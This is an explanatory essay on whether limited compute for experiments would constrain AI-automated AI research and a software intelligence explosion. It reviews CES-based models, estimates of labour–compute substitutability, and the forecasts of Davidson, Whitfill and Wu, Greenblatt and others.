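# Whether limited compute for experiments would hold back automated AI research

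## The question and the economic model behind it

Automated AI research is AI research done by AI systems, which propose new methods, write the code, run tests and interpret the results. AI companies already give part of this work to their models. If models do nearly all of it, a company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers, because it can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips is harder to increase. Forecasters and economists disagree about how far abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips, and much of the disagreement is about the numbers used in one small economic model.

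### Experiments and the chips they need

An experiment in AI research is usually a training run. For example, a researcher might suspect that reordering the training data would help a language model learn faster. Theory seldom settles such questions, so the researcher trains one model with the change and one without it, then compares their scores. Training requires a great deal of simple arithmetic on specialised chips, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the quantity of data. Chips that can run one test in a week could instead run a thousand tests, each a thousandth as large, in the same time.

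AI companies use computing power ("compute") for three things. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Training compute is used for the long runs that produce the models a company releases. Inference compute runs existing models, whether to answer customers or do research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give each its own symbol. They cite a press report that in 2024 OpenAI spent about one dollar on research compute for every three on training.

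The distinction between inference, experiment and training compute matters because a company could have enough inference compute to run many AI researchers but too little compute to test their ideas. Some models of automated research leave out this shortage. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, but the model counts only inference compute. Tadepalli warns that it cannot show whether a lack of experiment or training compute would stop an explosion.

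### Why the answer matters

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays constant. Better software produces better AI researchers, or more of them, and they improve the software further. Diminishing returns slow this process, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, names two major obstacles to the loop: a fixed supply of compute for experiments, and the months it can take to train each new generation of models.

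If the loop gets going, the pace of chip factory construction no longer limits the speed of AI progress. Forethought thinks the first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, and that safeguards adequate for one level of capability could become insufficient before anyone revised them. Many proposals for governing AI would track who owns chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Those compute thresholds go out of date quickly if better software keeps increasing what a given chip can do. If compute for experiments is the limit, progress stays tied to the supply of chips, which changes more slowly and is easier to monitor.

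### Davidson's 2023 model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses an economic simulation to estimate how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published the study. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and their inputs are capital, labour and compute adjusted for the quality of its software.

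The simulation treats research as a large set of tasks, which AI takes over as it improves. When AI can do half of them, people move to the other half and do twice as much of it, so output doubles. AI workers can then do far more of their half, but each increase helps less because the human half is still needed. How much less depends on a parameter, ρ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Negative values mean that the two are complements. Davidson's best guess for ρ between tasks was −0.5, at which even unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises output no more than eightfold.

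There are also tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking. In manufacturing and hardware research, machines and equipment do them. In software research, Davidson gave this role to the physical compute that runs experiments. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The summary gives no such estimate for software. Davidson based the value of −0.5 on evidence from elsewhere that he considered only weakly relevant, not on a measurement of how well labour replaces experiments.

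In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson used judgement to account for experiments when estimating the odds of a software explosion. His main quantity was the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does the research and r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Data on image recognition gave r = 2.9 before corrections. But compute for experiments had grown exponentially over the same years, and if a constant stock of chips would have allowed only half the improvement, the correct figure would be 1.45.

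He then asked how many experiments each doubling of efficiency requires. A doubling halves the compute needed for a test of the same capability. If the next doubling takes the same number of tests, the total compute needed falls. If it takes twice as many, the total stays the same. A fixed stock of chips becomes the constraint only if the number of tests more than doubles each time. According to Davidson's report, such rapid growth is unlikely when the aim is to do the same things with less compute. It is more likely when the aim is new capabilities, because more capable models can take more compute to test.

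On this reasoning, Davidson cut his guess for r from 3 to 2 and his probability of a software explosion from about 85% to about 70%. He also cut the likely software improvement from such an explosion from about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to two or three. He had no formula for these adjustments. The report mentions that compute could be modelled as performing a share of the research tasks, and says that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, seemed to be looking into this. Its open questions include how much big experiments drive progress compared with labour, and how fast progress would be with almost unlimited labour.

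### The ceiling on the pace of progress

The formula at the centre of the later debate is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Economists use it to predict output from labour and physical capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, with Y as the pace of software progress, K as experiment compute and L as cognitive labour:

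Y = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weight γ on compute, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and an abundance of one input makes up for a lack of the other. As ρ falls, the scarcer input matters more, until at very large negative values it alone determines the result. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function. Many papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. Negative values of ρ correspond to σ below 1.

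With K and L both set to 1 today, Y also equals 1. The ceiling on the speed-up is the value Y approaches as labour grows while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches γ^(1/ρ). With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. So with compute fixed, progress in this model never exceeds 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers the company adds and however clever they are.

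Any finite increase in labour gives less than the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase multiplies the pace of research by about 5. The labour term is 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.063; its average with 1 is about 0.53; and 0.53^(−2.5) is about 5. The same increase multiplies the pace by about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and by about 32, the square root of 1,000, at ρ = 0.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 1,000,000× labour | Maximum speed-up |
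|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

*Pace of software progress relative to today, with K = 1 and γ = 0.5.*

Small differences in ρ change the pace greatly at the right of the table but very little at the left. With ten times the labour, the pace is 2.4 at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data. Evidence from a period of modest growth in research labour is therefore a poor guide to what a millionfold increase would do.

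Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months. A maximum speed-up of 6 would shorten that to about a month, and one of 32 to less than a week. These figures don't allow for ideas becoming harder to find. For the substitution parameter, sceptics tend to use a value near −0.4 taken from manufacturing, while Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0.

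The compute weight deserves more attention than it gets. At ρ = −0.2, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 1,000, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the ceiling to about 4. Forethought uses 0.5 throughout and treats the weight as the less important parameter. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests estimating compute's share of research tasks from how a company divides its spending between compute and talent, but calls this problematic because companies also use compute to develop and run their models.

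### When growth becomes explosive

The CES function gives the pace of progress for a given amount of labour. In a software explosion the amount of labour itself depends on past progress, so the model also needs a law for how software improves over time. Whitfill and Wu use this one:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed for a given capability falls, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. F is total research effort, given by the CES function, and θ is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by only 1.6, and a 32-fold ceiling on effort would become an 11-fold ceiling on pace. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is below 1, the same effort buys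 a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and if φ is above 1, ideas get easier to find.

Labour, L, is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI workers. The number of AI workers is A times inference compute, divided by the compute needed to run one worker at the starting efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many workers. AI workers soon far outnumber the humans, and L then grows in proportion to A.

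What happens next depends on how strongly dA/dt responds to A. Where dA/dt is proportional to A^m, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. With m above 1 the doublings get shorter and shorter, and on paper A becomes infinite in a finite time. This is the explosive case. With m below 1 they get longer. Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth, with K constant, say when m exceeds 1:

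- **If σ < 1, growth is explosive only if φ > 1.** Compute and labour are complements, so research effort levels off at its ceiling however many AI workers there are. From then on only easier ideas could speed things up.
- **If σ = 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1.** More labour always raises effort, but only to the power 1−γ, because compute carries the rest of the weight and does not grow.
- **If σ > 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1.** Labour can replace compute, so effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the fixed stock of chips stops mattering.

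An invented example shows how much σ matters. Let φ = 0.3, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. If labour and compute are substitutes, m is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. At σ = 1, m is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer. If they are complements, m ends up at 0.3 and each doubling takes about 60% longer. The difficulty of finding ideas is the same in all three cases. In this notation r = λ/(1−φ), or about 1.14 here, so a test based only on whether r exceeds 1 would predict an explosion in all of them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through a labour-only scenario of this kind, but cautions that in practice experiments probably play a big role too.

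Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion. The plausibility of an explosion in their model therefore depends on σ, and their estimates of σ fall above or below 1 according to how they measure compute.

The conditions describe growth in the limit, as A rises without bound, which is a stricter test than most people worried about fast progress have in mind. Tadepalli's definition is similarly strict, requiring the growth rate to keep rising rather than surge temporarily. But Forethought counts as an explosion any rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. Unless φ exceeds 1, a σ below 1 rules out runaway growth in the long run, but a σ close enough to 1 could still allow an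 abrupt and very large advance. At ρ = −0.1, for example, σ is 0.91, and research effort could still grow about a thousandfold before reaching its ceiling.

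## The case that compute is the limit, and the replies to it

The sceptics start from the fact that progress in machine learning depends on experiments. As Davidson sets out their case in a 2025 note for Forethought, millions of AI researchers could certainly waste less compute than people do, but the savings end once every experiment is well designed. After that, adding researchers only means a longer wait for the same chips. And because ideas get harder to find, a fixed stock of chips produces less and less progress.

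### A figure borrowed from manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put the argument in economic terms in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They mainly discuss the wider economy, where they expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. But they also argue that progress in AI research needs data from experiments as well as thought. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They concede that the comparison shows only that compute matters, not how far labour could have replaced it.

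Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett wrote that at this value a software explosion would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. They considered an explosion unlikely by default, but thought their evidence was of low quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research.

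Davidson was not sure where the tenfold limit came from. He thought the argument rested on the ceiling, which is about six times today's pace at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. The limit also follows from the growth equation that Whitfill and Wu use. In that equation, progress accelerates only while r times labour's share is above 1. Labour's share is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. With equal weights it starts at a half, and at σ = 0.7 it falls quickly as the number of AI workers grows. If r is 2.4, acceleration stops when efficiency has grown 2.2-fold, and even if r is 3.5, it stops before efficiency has grown tenfold. Software would keep improving after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore follows from their figure, if a figure for factories applies to AI research.

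### How much of research is compute

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that a fixed stock of chips could prevent an explosion even at σ = 1. In that case, growth is explosive only if r multiplied by labour's weight exceeds 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated that weight from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's weight in the Cobb–Douglas function equals its share of the budget. They guessed that compute takes between 59% and 75% of the budget, and settled on two thirds. That cuts every estimate of r to a third of its previous value. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models had been above 1 when they measured research input by counting published papers, and all of these fall below 1 after the cut.

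They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models rose about threefold. These rates give an r just under 1 before the cut and about 0.3 after it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) arrives at about 1 with a similar calculation, in which efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

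Budget shares are a good guide to compute's weight only if companies spend well, and researchers' guesses suggest a lower weight. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland interviewed AI researchers about working with a tenth of their compute for AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In a Cobb–Douglas function, that implies a compute weight of about 0.22. With a weight of two thirds, the same cut would slow them by almost 80%.

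### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, the company had enough inference compute to run the copies, and its other compute kept growing at the usual rate. Each researcher first chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how long the company would need for progress that would normally take three, ten or 30 years.

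Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They expected small experiments to gain the most, because writing the code for these often takes longer than running them. Large experiments would gain less, since engineers remove most bugs at small scale first. The researchers disagreed about experiment design. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit any further gain. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so choosing better could bring large gains.

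The five interviewees' estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to a tenfold gain in software progress by assuming that software accounts for half of all AI progress. The interviewees gave higher figures, with a mean of 14, when asked about each source of improvement separately.

In the CES function with equal weights, a tenfold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of −0.2. The ends of the range correspond to about −0.5 and slightly above 0, so the answers are compatible with both the manufacturing figure and no ceiling. The interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and thought the interviewees' views were most typical of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

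Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, is more doubtful. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he argues that progress is too closely tied to increases in compute to become a self-sustaining loop. He describes research as messy work that depends on inspecting data and on expensive runs started on a hunch. He also doubts that companies short of chips would let AI systems decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of compute. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he adds that parallel agents tend to repeat one another's ideas. He expects the final constraint to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

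Much of this is an argument that AI will not fully automate research, rather than that fully automated research would run short of chips. A reader replied to the 2025 essay that AI systems better than the best human researchers could do the messy parts too. Lambert's remarks about compute and running time are harder to answer this way, because they apply however good the AI researchers are.

### Davidson's replies

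Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. In his note for Forethought, he gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research.

Most of the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. A software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions while the chips stayed the same, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, and equally any other single value, including one near 0.

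Most studies also measure the effect on output within a short time, and those that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ. Over the long run, ρ = 0 fits economic growth well. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that businesses need time to invent methods suited to a new balance of labour and machines. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in this way in days or weeks. But if finding the new methods takes experiments, thinking faster will shorten only part of the time needed.

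Manufacturing data cover changes in the number of workers but not in how smart or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how fast a company would make progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, compared with a company where all were as good as the median. The median answer was six times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labour could not speed up progress by more than that. The comparison slightly favours Davidson's argument, because real companies already employ their best researchers and so have less than a sixfold gain left to make. But Cunningham and colleagues share the underlying worry. They decline to choose a formula for combining people, AI and compute because, they argue, economists understand too little about what extra intelligence does for research.

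Davidson's range for ρ comes mostly from directly considering the maximum speed-up. He asked himself, and AI researchers, what unlimited superintelligent labour could do with today's chips. It could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, these correspond to ρ below −0.3 and −0.2 respectively, so he settles on a range from −0.2 to 0. He accepts that a sceptic could simply maintain that the maximum is low. At least one of the five interviewees came close to doing so, estimating that 900 times the labour would double progress.

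His last reply is that the model allows for only one way of doing research, whereas AI might improve by several routes, such as extrapolating from small tests, building better tools around existing models or generating training data. Only one of these routes has to avoid the shortage of compute. He also expects better software to reduce the compute that experiments need, which helps only if small experiments remain useful. But a route that needs little compute may produce only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that spends its compute on two processes, where AI improves only one. If each process uses half the compute at the start, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

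### How constrained research already is

Davidson's ceilings all assume that labour and compute carry equal weight today. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the formula's predictions depend on how constrained research already is. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum speed-up is 243 times if the compute weight is one third, but under 8 times if it is two thirds. In his example, a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher could apply the same formula with equal weights and conclude that extra researchers would never speed things up more than a few times, though real companies already exceed that limit by a wide margin.

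Davidson answered that neither researchers nor compute is overwhelmingly scarce at present, since companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers ask for more compute. This rules out an extreme weight on compute, but the weight could still be one third or two thirds. Greenblatt guesses that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4.

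| Basis for the compute weight | γ | Maximum speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | r × labour's weight, if r = 2.4 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews for AI 2027 | 0.22 | about 1,900 | 1.9 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 0.4 | about 100 | 1.4 |
| Davidson's assumption | 0.5 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill's budget share | 0.67 | 8 | 0.8 |

*The third column is the ceiling when compute and labour are mild complements. In the fourth, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates.*

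The weight given to compute also affects Davidson's argument from plausible ceilings. If that weight is two thirds, the maximum speed-up is at least 30 only if ρ is above −0.12.

Greenblatt's second objection is historical. Over about 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips are almost worthless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips became cheaper, and he thinks they plainly have not. Davidson agreed that this history counts against values of ρ below −0.2. The sceptics' best reply is to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because the number of such experiments has grown far less.

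Forethought also considers a company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, it would make progress about 190 times more slowly than a company does today, yet 900 times more labour would make today's company only 5 times faster. Greenblatt thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of labour ran out just above current staffing. But companies hire researchers and buy chips together, and try to keep either from becoming much scarcer than the other, which explains part of the coincidence. A company that has balanced the two well will gain disappointingly little from a huge increase in just one.

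### From speed-ups to forecasts

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a rise in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude within a year. At the usual pace, with efficiency doubling every six months, software progress would take more than eight years to produce that rise. A year would therefore be too short if software progress could speed up by at most a factor of 6. A year could be enough if the maximum were 32, but the speed-up would have to average a quarter of that maximum for the whole year, while ideas became harder to find.

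He also thinks that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. On his account, ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give similar results when labour is between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution, and the results differ greatly only when it reaches about 100,000 times. This overstates how similar the results are in the lower range. At 1,000 times the labour, the pace already differs threefold, which could mean that an advance takes a year instead of four months.

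Another forecast from the same group, written by Daniel Eth and Davidson for Forethought in March 2025, assumes more favourable conditions. They compared the growth of AI efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers, and found that returns to research were probably high enough for progress to accelerate. They treated scarce compute as an obstacle with plausible workarounds. Davidson later described the report as assuming ρ = 0, a value he thought was "likely a bit too high".

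Davidson and Tom Houlden kept the assumption in the Forethought paper of August 2025. They simulated a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed, and whose compute then stays constant. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Its later pace depends on the returns to labour alone, for which they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of AI progress here includes the usual gains from both software and compute, so three years of it requires about six years' worth of software improvement.

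The median of 1.2 includes only a small deduction for compute. Davidson and Houlden started with data on computer vision, raised their estimate to about 4, and then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. Ho and Whitfill's calculation would cut it to about 1.3 instead. If the remaining corrections stayed the same, the median would be about 0.5. One of those corrections, for the fixed scale of hardware, may partly count the same effect twice, but without it the median would still be just under 1.

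The forecast is just as sensitive to σ. At ρ = −0.2, a 900-fold increase in labour still makes research about ten times faster, which is close to the median jump in the simulation. But labour's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers the median return to labour from 1.2 to about 0.5. Each doubling of software would then take about 9% longer than the one before, instead of 3% less time. With the simulation's distribution of returns, the probability that progress accelerates after the jump drops from about 60% to under 20%. Even a ρ of −0.05 removes the acceleration at the median values. Over most of the range that Davidson considers likely, research would therefore become much faster and then, in the median case, gradually slow down.

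Economists have not settled the matter since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the attempt to measure how well labour replaces experiment compute as inconclusive. They list compute shortages among the best evidence against an acceleration, and they roughly estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain one, though it is getting stronger. Two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, had discussed the work in a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

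## Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that compute for experiments is fixed once the supply of chips stops growing. Even with fixed compute, researchers could run more experiments if better software reduced the compute each one takes. The limit on research effort would then rise along with the number of AI workers.

### What happens when experiments get cheaper

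Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI workers a company can run. If its experiments use models of a fixed capability, the number of experiments doubles too. In the growth equation that Whitfill and Wu use, experiment compute K then becomes AK, and labour is also proportional to A. Doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles its output, so A can move outside the brackets:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(AK, AL₀)^λ = θ A^(φ+λ) F(K, L₀)^λ

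L₀ is the AI workforce at the starting efficiency, so F(K, L₀) is constant. Growth is explosive if φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. Complementary inputs hold back growth only when one falls behind the other, and here they grow together.

Whitfill and Wu also consider a less favourable case, in which only near-frontier experiments are useful. A company can then run E = xK/T experiments, where K is its compute for experiments, T is its compute for training, and x allows for extrapolation from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Better software multiplies the effective compute for experiments and for the largest model by the same factor, A, so the ratio becomes xAK/(AT) and A cancels. A company that uses three times as much compute for training as for experiments, and whose tests must be 1% of full size, can run 33 tests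 per training run both before and after the improvement. If σ is below 1, an explosion again requires φ above 1.

Whitfill has pointed out that the company might escape this limit if it stopped training more capable models and used each improvement to train equally capable ones with less compute. The A in the denominator would then stay constant while the one in the numerator rose, and the limit would lift again. The company would have more AI researchers, each needing less compute, but they would be no more capable. It could later use that workforce, and its much better algorithms, to train a far more capable model. How much it could gain before then depends on the minimum compute needed for a model of today's capability, which nobody knows.

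There are also cases in between, because experiments mostly involve training while AI workers run on inference, and the two may gain efficiency at different rates. If the number of useful experiments grows as A^η, with σ below 1 and η between 0 and 1, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress, and the condition becomes φ + ηλ > 1. The table applies this condition to the earlier invented example, with φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8.

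| What a useful experiment requires | η | φ + ηλ | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of fixed capability | 1 | 1.1 | 7% shorter than the last |
| Something in between | 0.5 | 0.7 | 23% longer |
| A fixed fraction of the largest training run | 0 | 0.3 | about 60% longer |

*Long-run growth with a fixed stock of chips and σ below 1.*

In this example, progress accelerates only if η is above 0.875, so the compute needed per experiment would have to fall almost as fast as the compute needed per AI worker. Better extrapolation would have the same effect as reducing the compute per experiment. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, which amounts to assuming that AI systems extrapolate no better than people. For x to rise in proportion to A, tests on models of today's capability would have to remain informative about models trained with thousands of times more effective compute.

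### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company minimising its costs buys more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and shifts further the more easily one input replaces the other. In the CES function, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade. If a tenfold rise in w/r goes with a tenfold rise in compute per employee, σ is 1. If it goes with a hundredfold rise, σ is 2.

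The regression used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and chip prices from rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The regression gave σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data.

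A second version uses near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, which adds training compute to the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

This time σ was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu attribute the reversal to training runs growing so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute. The two estimates also differed in this way when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data (2.30 and −0.01).

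Their only figures for research compute came from the press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. With K equal to T/3, the left-hand side of the equation is ln T − ln H − ln 3. The second regression therefore uses training compute to explain a quantity that consists largely of training compute. It fits 98% of the variation, and the price ratio can explain only how headcount differs among company-years with similar training compute. If headcount barely responded to prices, we would expect this arithmetic to produce a σ near zero, however research works.

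Under the same assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant throughout the data, apart from any changes in x. If an input never varies, we cannot estimate from the data how well something else replaces it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They also argue in its favour that if the first version were correct, adding training compute should have left σ unchanged. But training compute is nearly a copy of the variable to be explained, so adding it could easily change σ even if the first version were correct.

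The first estimate is also open to doubt. It effectively measures training compute per employee, which companies had reasons to increase other than replacing researchers. It also ignores that better software makes experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the effective price of an experiment fell much faster than chip rental prices did, so the same purchases imply a weaker response to price. Adjusting compute prices for this lowers σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which is not clearly below 1. But if experiments do get cheaper at the same rate as A grows, the growth condition no longer depends on σ.

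### Whether experiments have kept pace

In his note for Forethought, Davidson answered the near-frontier argument with evidence from the past decade. The largest training runs have grown so fast that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

Near-frontier experiments may not have become scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the global stock of AI chips is now growing about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year. But Greenblatt's rough figure of eight orders of magnitude in 13 years implies that experiment compute grew about fourfold a year. In that case, the number of near-frontier experiments after 13 years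 could be anywhere from a twelfth to one and a half times what it was at the start.

Davidson's reply would hold even if the number of near-frontier experiments had only stayed constant. With φ below 1, progress slows unless research effort grows. If the number of these experiments was constant and labour could not replace them at all, progress should have slowed despite the thousandfold growth in research labour. Progress stayed steady, so either labour did help, researchers got better at extrapolating, or smaller experiments were enough.

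*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) supports the last of these. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in pre-training (the main phase of training, on large amounts of text). For each, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, although testing some of these took a lot of hardware.

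Among the other innovations, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. At these rates, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrink ten- to thirtyfold relative to the largest runs every five years. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the near-frontier argument, in which useful experiments stay a constant fraction of the largest runs.

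The figures leave out failed experiments, research that companies kept secret, and the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale. The last omission matters most here because the near-frontier argument is about checking at scale. Peter Barnett also counts every innovation equally. If a few matter far more than the rest, it is not very reassuring that half needed little compute. But the most important one, the transformer design behind today's language models, also needed little compute. Its experiments took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations on eight chips, less than a hundred-thousandth of a leading training run in 2025.

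In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) accepts that researchers do not need constant full-size runs, but thinks Davidson overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. A test on hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but would have been enormous a few years ago. Such mid-sized tests may be large enough to show which ideas will work at scale. The transformer fits this account fairly well. Its experiments are tiny by today's standards, but in 2017 they took about half as much compute as training one of the leading translation models it beat.

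This objection concerns the absolute size of experiments, and its implication differs from that of the near-frontier argument. If an idea's benefits appear only in models above a certain level of capability, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more tests. The shortage persists only if the required level keeps rising.

### How much progress came from scale

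Davidson's reply also assumes that measured algorithmic progress reflects new discoveries. Work on scale-dependent improvements casts doubt on that assumption. An earlier study estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to its sources by building small models with and without the period's main innovations.

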